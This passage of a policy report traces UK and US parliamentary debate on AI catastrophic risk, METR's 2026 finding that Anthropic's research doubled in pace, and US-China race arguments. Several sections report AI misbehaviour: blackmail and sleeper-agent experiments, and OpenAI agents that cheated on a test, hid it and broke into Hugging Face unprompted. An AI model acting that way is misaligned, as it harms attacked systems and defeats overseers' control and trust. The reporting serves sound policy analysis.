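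The same suspicion led the committee to call for the government to change direction. In March 2023 ministers had published a policy paper that stressed innovation. Over the next eight months they announced a summit on AI safety and disbanded the AI Council, an expert body that had promoted AI in business and society. They also turned a taskforce meant partly to build up British capabilities into the AI Safety Institute. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, said the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, conceded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 28 November that the emphasis had shifted. He denied that ministers had to choose between innovation and safety, because people would not adopt AI unless it was safe.

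The committee concluded that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It wanted a more positive vision, more support for research and business, and advisers to the Institute who knew about ethics and social science as well as security. It argued that the country could not lead on AI safety without a thriving industry, because people learn the skills to test advanced models largely by building them.

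Spending figures only partly support the complaint. Ministers had committed about £400 million to the Institute up to the end of the decade. In the same year they announced £1.4 billion for advanced computing for researchers and businesses. McLean insisted that officials were still balancing present harms, longer-term dangers and opportunities. The committee had a stronger case on regulation, because the central teams meant to support every regulator dealing with AI had 23 staff between them.

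Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, wrote that the committee criticised a disproportionate emphasis on AI safety. That is accurate, but the committee also asked for new legal powers over dangerous models.

### Could the fears be exaggerated if nobody would see the danger coming?

The committee's two positions do not contradict each other outright, because an event can be very unlikely even if nobody knows its warning signs. Members had good reason to be confident about the first three years. Language models in 2023 invented facts, struggled with multi-step tasks and could not carry out long plans. Even Russell, the most worried of the witnesses the committee quoted on the subject, agreed that the existing models were not the main danger.

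The committee's confidence about the following seven years is harder to justify. An epidemiologist can say that one case of swine flu will probably not start a pandemic, because scientists know the steps involved and how often each fails. McLean had told the committee that nobody could list the steps to an AI catastrophe. Without such a list, a ten-year forecast rests on general judgement, and the witnesses' judgements differed. The committee wrote that there was no consensus on the long-term likelihood of existential risk.

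For the same reason, the committee went too far in calling concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". To know that people overstate a risk, one needs some idea of how large it is. The committee could more easily have defended the narrower claim that existential risk was taking up too much of ministers' time, because someone could accept that while believing the risk to be real and of unknown size.

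Self-improvement makes the missing indicators more important, because a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, reminded the committee that Parliament had passed its law on fertility treatment 12 years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. That had left time for a careful public inquiry. "We do not have 12 years", she said of AI. If AI systems sped up AI research, the time between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself could shrink further. The committee itself said that unexpected leaps were a realistic possibility and hard to forecast.

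The committee asked ministers to find out what signs would show that a catastrophe was approaching, without asking them to act as though one were near. This advice largely met the fair objection that no government can prepare for every danger that experts are unable to describe. It also largely met the concern that vague fears should not outrank fraud, child abuse and election interference, which were already happening.

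### Warning indicators and mandatory tests

The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning indicators for each. This closely followed McLean's diagnosis, because no one could say what to measure until the pathways had been described. It wanted the Institute then to plan countermeasures that could work on a large scale and encourage developers to build systems that were safe by design. The committee did not suggest any indicators itself.

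The committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". Developers would share the results with the government. The government would gain powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend releases, recall products and order websites to take models down. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had voluntarily agreed to give the government early access to their models, but members thought it naive to rely on this for long. OpenAI's leadership crisis that November had shown that the people who make such promises can be replaced suddenly, and Camrose acknowledged that there were no testing agreements with Chinese companies.

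Officials could select models for testing by their size, cost, computing power or abilities, and the committee thought abilities mattered most but were the hardest to measure. McLean said that no AI test yet came close to even the first stage of a drug trial. The committee opposed extensive new legislation aimed only at language models because it considered the technology too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great, so it left open how ministers would obtain some of these powers. Ministers replied on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023).

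Most of the proposed powers applied when a company released a model, so, like Amodei's 2023 proposal for tests before public release, they did not cover models used only inside the company. The committee knew that companies kept some models in-house. One diagram in its report has a category for such models, and another includes a note that outsiders find fully closed systems hard to audit. The power to enforce safety recommendations might have covered an unreleased model, but only if the company had to test it before using it to do research, and the committee did not say whether companies would have to do so.

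## How did the government answer the Lords report, and has its forecast held?

Ministers told the Lords committee in spring 2024 that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need binding rules, but they did not promise the warning indicators the committee had asked for. The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. With about two months left, its main prediction has held, since AI has not caused a catastrophe in the UK. The report's account of what AI systems could do is now badly out of date, especially on automated AI research, which it covered in one short paragraph in its chapter on trends.

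### What ministers promised in spring 2024

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative secretary of state for science, replied on 17 April. Donelan (2024) gave a single response to the committee's 14 findings and recommendations on risk. She wrote that the government took its responsibility for reducing catastrophic risks very seriously, and described two teams that worked on them. The Central AI Risk Function, inside her department, kept a register of AI risks that ranged from bias to catastrophe. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was developing its ability to test models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society.

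The committee had wanted AISI to publish the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the signs that one was approaching. Donelan neither accepted nor rejected this request. Her reply uses "warning indicators" and "existential" once each, both in a passage restating the committee's summary, so ministers did not comment on the committee's conclusion that existential fears were exaggerated.

The risk register could only partly replace indicators. Officials could use it to record how likely and how harmful they thought an event was, but they would still need to know what to watch for. The committee had also asked ministers to publish a register. Donelan said her officials were making theirs consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, but did not say that anyone outside government would see it.

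She was more forthcoming about mandatory tests. The committee had called it naive to rely on voluntary agreements for long, and she agreed that every country would eventually have to legislate, partly because companies were competing so hard to release more capable systems. But she set no date, and ministers would not "rush to regulate" before they understood the risks and knew which remedies worked. This partly matched the committee's own position, as it had opposed a new law aimed only at language models.

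Donelan's position was circular. She wanted a mature understanding of the risks before legislating, but the committee had asked for pathways and indicators because nobody had that understanding. If the government did not commission the work, it could keep saying truthfully that it did not yet know enough to act.

The committee did not press the point in public. When Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May, she praised "far-sighted thinking" in several areas. Her main complaints concerned copyright and market competition, according to the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) discussed those subjects as well as regulatory capture and research funding, but did not mention indicators. She added that AISI "is not a regulator", so if its staff found a dangerous model, someone else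 would need the legal power to stop its release. Less than a week later, the prime minister called the general election that brought Labour to power.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had been studying the same questions in an inquiry that ran from October 2022 to May 2024 and produced two reports, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. In the interim report of August 2023, the MPs listed a possible threat to human life among twelve challenges in governing AI. They wrote that if such a threat was possible, the rules should protect against it. Six months later, the Lords committee made a bolder claim by saying how likely the threat was and over what period.

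### The debate of 21 November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report nine months after the committee published it. Stowell opened by saying that the country still needed "better early warning indicators" for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, particularly as AI systems became able to direct themselves. She also said that the greatest danger was failing to seize the technology's opportunities (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

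Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member of her committee, had not shared this optimism. He recalled that Michael Wooldridge, the specialist adviser, had urged members at the outset to focus on the positive side. Griffiths had disagreed. He told the House about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime project to build an atomic bomb once Germany no longer seemed to be building one, and later organised conferences on the dangers of nuclear weapons. Griffiths wanted AI developers to speak up in the same way, because legislation was already behind.

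Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, attacked its conclusions most directly. He accepted that criminals and careless companies might misuse AI, but was more worried that people would lose control of systems with goals of their own. The committee had judged this a remote possibility, and almost certain not to happen within three years. He thought that was little comfort to anyone hoping to live longer than that. Geoffrey Hinton had told him "It's a good time to be 76" when he asked for some good news.

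Strasburger argued that people get no second chance after extinction, so they should pay to avoid it even if it is very unlikely, just as they pay for fire insurance. The committee had devoted seven of its 259 paragraphs to existential risk and ended by hoping that concern about it would decline, a hope Strasburger was unwilling to rely on.

The argument multiplies the chance of extinction by the number of people alive. If the chance over ten years were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the expected loss among eight billion people would be eight million lives. That is 8,000 times the death toll at which an event starts to count as catastrophic on the committee's scale. Even at one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives.

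A sceptic can reply that the same calculation would justify spending money on any imaginable disaster, and that it doesn't show whether a given precaution would reduce the risk. People who insure a house know roughly how often houses burn down and what the policy will pay, but nobody could tell the Lords how likely an AI disaster was or how much a precaution would help. This is a reasonable objection to expensive precautions, but a much weaker one to cheap research into what the danger would look like. Strasburger's reasoning therefore counts against the committee's claim that people were exaggerating, and supports its request for indicators.

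Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent. He still thought the possibility needed a regulatory response, because superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones.

Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former chief scientific adviser, answered for the new government. He said that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He quoted Yann LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", contrasted this with Hinton's warnings, and placed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind between the two. Strasburger had asked what steps ministers were taking, and Vallance replied that the Central AI Risk Function was monitoring AI risks. He said that in the long term this monitoring must cover whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge, and what effect it would have.

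Vallance's answer was more open-minded than the committee's because he did not call anyone's fears exaggerated. But it was also thin, because three famous scientists' opinions do not amount to an estimate, and he did not say what evidence his officials would need before concluding that autonomous harm was emerging.

He promised more on regulation than Donelan had. The government would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies that developed the most advanced models, and would give AISI a basis in law. He said the legislation would focus on "systems that are coming tomorrow". But when asked about mandatory safety tests, he said the voluntary arrangement was right because companies wanted to come to AISI. His answers left it unclear what the new law would require companies to do.

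Lord Tarassenko pointed out that new evidence about where language models were heading had emerged in less than ten months. Developers were shifting their attention from ever larger training sets to models that reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1. But he then discussed health data, and none of the main speeches in the debate discussed AI that builds better AI.

### No catastrophe so far

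The committee said AI was not likely to cause thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage within three years. By December 2026, AI had not caused harm on that scale or come close to it. The committee also judged that an existential disaster was almost certain not to happen within the same three years, and that has held too. Its ten-year forecast runs to early 2034.

These results are only slight evidence that the committee judged the risk well. Suppose that in February 2024 one forecaster gave a catastrophe a 1% chance within three years and another gave it 25%. Both expected three years without one, the first with 99% confidence and the second with 75%. After three such years, someone who began by trusting them equally should favour the first by only about 57% to 43%.

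Several of the committee's other statements were about the abilities of AI systems, which people can measure without waiting for a disaster. A better test is therefore whether the committee understood what these systems could do and how fast that was changing.

### "Some automation of model development may occur"

The committee thought developers might come to use AI to build AI, which might significantly speed up some aspects of the work. The best check on this forecast comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers also ran the 2023 agent tests that the committee relied on.

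In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

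METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses a company index that combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had grown before and after October 2025, and got different answers depending on how it did the comparison:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
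|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models, in which case comparisons based on those tests would understate its progress.

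A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is responsible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

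The committee's prediction of "some automation" came true, but it was much too modest. The phrase would accurately describe programmers accepting suggested lines of code, but it is a poor description of a company where the rate of progress doubled and AI may have contributed most of the increase.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. METR's staff also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems. The tests mostly involve problems with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration across the industry, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more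 easily. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

A doubling of the pace also does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. In Forethought's model, that depends on whether r is above 1, which requires each improvement in AI to shorten the wait for the next. METR compared two periods at a company where people still worked and computing power was still growing, and r cannot be determined from one such comparison. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the scenario in Davidson's article remains possible. The committee had cited that article in a footnote but had not discussed it.

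### Longer tasks

In early 2024 the committee wrote that language models still struggled with multi-step tasks. It also quoted Stuart Russell's view that they could not make and carry out long-term plans, a weakness that made it easier to dismiss the risk of an existential disaster within ten years.

METR tracks this ability with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By a stricter standard, a later model succeeded 80% of the time on programming tasks that take an expert 1 hour and 10 minutes. METR now says the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

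A model that can reliably do an hour of an expert's programming no longer has the difficulty with multi-step tasks that the committee described, at least in software. The committee deserves some credit for saying that improvement in carrying out complex tasks was highly likely within three years, but it did not consider how rapid improvement would affect its ten-year forecast.

Russell meant the more demanding ability to plan in the real world well enough to overcome human resistance, which software tasks with checkable answers do not test. METR's evidence therefore weakens one of the committee's reasons for confidence about the decade but does not remove it. Someone making the same forecast in December 2026 could not simply say that the ability was missing and nobody knew how to supply it.

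### Open models and self-improving agents

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee expected models that anyone can download to multiply and improve, but not to overtake the best closed models across a broad range of tests within three years. This forecast has held, as the strongest models were still closed in December 2026.

For safety, however, how far open models trail closed ones matters more than which are ahead. The committee thought catastrophe would become harder to rule out as open models spread. Google DeepMind had told it that users can get round any safeguard once a model is openly available, and that nobody can reverse the release. The committee also heard that people could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. If open models trail closed ones by a fixed period, defenders have that long to prepare for each new dangerous ability.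 When AI progress speeds up, closed models gain more ability in that period, so defenders have more to prepare for in the same time.

The committee said that self-improving hacking agents did not exist at the time of its report, though developers were making progress on their components. In a footnote, it cited a government assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025.

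Some of those parts now exist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone telling them to, which shows that agents can carry out and coordinate an attack. It does not show that they improved themselves during the attack. METR measured a different kind of self-improvement, in which a company's staff used AI models to develop better ones on the company's own computers.

Companies' internal research has therefore advanced further towards self-improvement than hacking tools have, and the recalls and take-down orders the committee proposed would not cover that research.

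### Who has warning indicators now?

Neither Donelan nor Vallance committed AISI to publishing the pathways and indicators the committee wanted, and Stowell was still asking for better indicators in November 2024.

In that month's debate, Vallance pointed to a detailed report that AISI had just published on its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Such tests are useful because nobody can set a warning level for an ability without first measuring it. But ministers cannot tell from one model's test result what would have to happen next for that ability to lead to a catastrophe, or how high a score should worry them. Angela McLean had described both gaps to the committee.

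AI companies have meanwhile written their own indicators. Anthropic set an early warning threshold for the risks from automated research and reports on whether its models have crossed it. This is close to what the committee had in mind, and it applies to models that a company uses only internally. However, the company chooses the threshold, collects the evidence and decides how much of it to publish.

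Outside reviewers have twice criticized how Anthropic made its case. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

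The second disagreement concerned Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a useful warning has to come while the danger is still low.

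In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR's staff could also read a private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate of just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

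The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's later estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. An indicator with that much error cannot show exactly when a company crosses a threshold, so a government that relied on one would have to decide in advance how to act on a probable crossing. It would also need the private figures. A minister who read only the public version in August would have learned that the speed-up was below two, but not that the company thought it might be higher.

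## How did competition with China change the discussion in Congress in 2025?

In 2025, competition with China gave members of Congress a reason both to take AGI seriously and to avoid regulating it. On 19 November 2024, a body that advises Congress on China had urged it to fund a race for AGI. In May 2025, Sam Altman told senators that government approval of new models, which he had proposed in 2023, would be "disastrous". In June, members of a House committee on China asked about superintelligence, loss of control and AI that does its own research, and one witness told them that no country could win a race to superintelligence.

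### The call for a Manhattan Project

The first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

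The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, pointed out that these two criteria conflict. A system that only equals people meets the first but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress would therefore have had trouble telling when the project had succeeded.

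The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave its reasons in a chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners argued that a country with an early lead in key technologies would shift the balance of power and profit from its lead far into the century. One consultancy estimated that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. AI could also help armies find targets and make decisions faster. None of these benefits requires AGI, which the commissioners did not discuss in their pages on AI.

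They did not give self-accelerating progress as a reason, but they did describe other feedback loops. Companies that buy Nvidia's chips train more developers to use its software, and those developers want more Nvidia chips. Some scholars feared that Chinese surveillance would produce data that improved AI, which would in turn improve surveillance. In both loops, people still design the AI. In the chapter's introduction and its pages on AI, the word "self-improvement" appears only in a translated Chinese slogan about technological self-reliance.

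When Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, presented the report, he said that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). Recursive self-improvement is one possible reason why the United States could never catch up, but Kuiken did not mention it or give another reason.

In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), a reporter asked Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI. He said that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. His preference is a reason to care who builds AGI first, but building it first does not help if the builder cannot control it.

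The evidence that China was racing to build AGI was also weak. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was doing so, but Obsolete found nothing in the 793-page report to support this. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and its target for the size of the industry looked like ordinary economic ambition. The commissioners cited estimates that Chinese companies were at least one or two years behind American ones.

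Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a powerful model. Kuiken had told his colleagues to expect such surprises. In May, he said he assumed that China's best work was still "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). This may be a prudent assumption for a defence planner, but it is nearly impossible to disprove, because China could always be keeping a stronger model secret. Obsolete compared the mood to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

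### Altman's change of position

Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the hearing, and executives from Microsoft and the computing companies AMD and CoreWeave also testified. Tech Policy Press described a marked shift in stance among some industry leaders, including Altman.

*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's comparison of Sam Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimonies. In 2023, Altman wanted an agency that could license powerful systems and "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". In 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

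Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked Altman whether having no rules would work. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" and do real damage. He also gave competitive reasons, which thezvi paraphrases: American models were the best, but their lead was not huge; Europe's rules had delayed OpenAI's products there; and the United States needed to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake".

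These are reasonable arguments about the burden of regulation, but they do not address the danger that Altman's licence was meant to prevent, which in his 2023 example was a model that could copy itself and escape. He also told Schatz that people want to board an aeroplane without testing its safety themselves. They can partly because regulators certify aircraft before airlines fly them, so the comparison better suits his earlier support for licensing.

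OpenAI was a leading developer in both years, so Altman's business interests had not obviously changed. thezvi guessed that he was representing his company and fitting in with the new political mood. The mood had certainly changed, and by thezvi's account the hearing contained almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of existential ones. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana did mention "Terminator and Skynet", the killer robot and rogue computer of the films, and then asked each witness for five words on what government should do to win the race.

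Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what the race was for. In the blog's paraphrase, Altman wanted other countries to use American chips and ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Brad Smith also stressed adoption abroad. A company can win that race without building AGI and can later lose customers to a better product, whereas the race the Commission had described would end with a lasting winner.

### The House China committee, 25 June 2025

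Seven weeks later, 16 members attended a hearing on AI by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, presided, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). Most of the discussion was about how the US could lead in AI, but Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. thezvi, who quotes him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a member-by-member account based on the video, was less impressed.

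The three witnesses defined the contest differently. Thomas Mahnken, who headed the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, described a rivalry that would shape world politics for decades (Mahnken, 2025, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought America could win the race to build powerful AI, but he called winning "necessary but not sufficient" because developers also had to get safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He expected someone to be able to build a "country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said there were two races and only one had a winner.

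Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, opened with a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army that had escaped human control. He said no AGI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill to that effect.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about Anthropic's own experiments and asked whether he should worry. In one test scenario, the company's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Another experiment showed that a model could behave normally for months before a hidden "sleeper agent" activated. Clark replied that Anthropic published such findings so that people could deal with them. He added that testing a model for hidden behaviour would probably take a month, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

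Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then raised automated AI research directly, saying that modern AI in effect writes its own rules and that systems would "soon have the capability to conduct their own research and development". No senator had raised the subject so plainly in the Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024. Clark answered that it urgently needed more research, and that nobody would want an AI capable of blackmail to design its successor. His answer connected Dunn's worry to Moran's, since a faulty model could pass its fault on to its successor.

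Moran also asked which line China must not cross, and Beall said automated research and development. His answer made self-improvement a matter of national security. But Moran had asked only about China, and the companies closest to that line, including Clark's, were American.

A red line is also of little use if nobody can tell when someone crosses it. Foreign intelligence agencies can look for data centres and count chip shipments, but a data centre looks the same whether people or AI systems plan the experiments inside. Beall wanted the government to gather information on AGI urgently, and starting early makes sense because automated research is hard to detect.

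Several exchanges ended before producing a useful answer about superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the subject at the end of her five minutes, leaving no time for an answer. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI. Beall began his answer with missiles and autonomous weapons and ran out of time as he reached superintelligence.

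When a member asked about making outside safety checks compulsory, Clark thought it was too early because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, powerful AI would arrive perhaps six months after that, leaving Congress very little time to pass a law.

### Would the first country to get there stay ahead?

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the June hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Clark agreed that the work should happen in America, but noted that private companies were doing it, unlike in the Manhattan Project.

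Torres gave the conclusion of an argument that circulates widely in Washington. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin sets out its central step in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Whoever reaches AGI first, on this view, uses recursive self-improvement to move ahead at the speed of machines instead of human programmers. To conclude that this country wins, one has to accept five premises:

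1. AI systems can take over most AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
3. The country behind cannot copy or steal the leader's advances.
4. The leader can turn better AI into lasting economic or military power before others respond.
5. The leader keeps control of its systems.

Forethought's model, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1, makes it possible to see what the speed of improvement does to a lead. Suppose two countries have equal chips and follow the same path, the first doubling takes a year, and one country starts a year before the other. The table gives the quality of the leader's AI as a multiple of the follower's:

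| r | One year after the leader starts | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2.9 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

The follower is exactly one year behind in every row. That year matters more and more over time if r is 2, and less and less if r is 0.5. Nobody yet knows which row is right, so members of Congress have no sound basis for being sure that the first country will win for good.

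The table also doesn't account for rivals copying the leader's technology. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* argues, in a passage on trade secrets, that the government has a critical security interest in protecting the leading laboratories, which plan to build AGI and then superintelligence. At the June hearing Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, accused Chinese laboratories of stealing American technology and asked about DeepSeek's ability to copy it quickly. If she was right, the leader would keep its advantage only until its technology was stolen again. Hawks who say that China copies everything and that the first country will win forever need to explain how the winner would stop the copying.

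Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Obsolete quotes at length, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead in AI. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy fast growth until China caught up. A compounding lead would partly answer the question, because one year would become a much larger advantage. It would also give China its strongest reason to steal the technology or attack before the gap grew, so the period just after one country pulls ahead might be the most dangerous.

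*Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how China could also build a compounding lead through its factories. Chinese manufacturers use open AI models, collect data from their production lines and use it to improve their AI. The more they can do with modest chips, the less American export controls slow them down. China might then gain an industrial advantage even if an American company reached AGI first.

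### Beall's objection

Beall disputed the premise that the country leading the race to superintelligence would keep control of what it builds. He told the committee in writing that the race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). If a country builds a system that it cannot direct or stop, being first determines only where the disaster starts. In a talk outside Congress, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he described the ordinary contest with China as familiar great-power competition and the superintelligence race as "humanity against time", and warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe".

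A supporter of racing can reply that China might build the same system with less care, so the safest course is for America to build it first. Clark's written testimony leans toward this view. Whether the argument works depends on how much safety a country gives up for speed. Nobody at the hearing had real figures for this, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose a careful United States has a 60% chance of coming first and, if it does, a 90% chance of keeping control of the system. Its chance of doing both is 54%. If hurrying raises the chance of coming first to 80% but lowers the chance of control to 60%, the combined chance falls to 48%. If hurrying lowers the chance of control only to 80%, the combined chance rises to 64%.

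Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said that so far they were not. He said airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars, and reliable AI would help American companies in the same way. This is a good point about products, but not about models that companies keep for their own research. Mahnken thought too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and said there was no parallel conversation in China.

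That last claim was exaggerated, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recorded that China joined the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and held talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commission also found that China had shown little willingness to limit military uses of AI, which is a fair reason to doubt that talks would achieve much.

Beall proposed that the US compete with China in the race for business and military power while opening a narrow dialogue about the race to superintelligence. If the two countries could verify each other's conduct, he wrote, "maybe there could be a deal". But the same chips, engineers and models serve both races, so a government that heavily funds the first will speed up the second unless it can tell its companies where to stop, and the US had no rule for that in 2025.

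### Other hearings that year

Elsewhere in Congress, the race with China usually meant something closer to the contest for customers that Altman described. According to a transcript published by Hendrix's outlet, one speaker at a House hearing on DeepSeek warned that America could lose its leadership in AI infrastructure if China overtook it in open models. The speaker wanted American standards to prevail. *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Republicans at a House Energy and Commerce hearing on 21 May criticised Europe's AI law and said the United States must stay ahead of China.

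An example of AI helping to improve AI entered the record on 17 September, when Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, submitted an article from Google to a House Oversight subcommittee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow*. The article was about AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Google's Gemini models that designs advanced algorithms. Such an agent could contribute to recursive self-improvement in the wide sense. The submission does not show that any of Burlison's colleagues read the article.

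## What did Congress hear about automated AI research in 2026?

On 30 September 2026, two witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies might fully automate their research within a few years, after which AI systems would build their own successors. Nathaniel Moran had raised automated research briefly at a 2025 hearing on China, but now one of the witnesses made it the core of his testimony and gave senators a date, a probability and a proposal to slow the work down. The subcommittee had called the hearing because of a break-in by hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July. Its chairman mainly wanted to know who should pay for such attacks, and several senators responded to the argument about automated research by asking about China.

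### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and had then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

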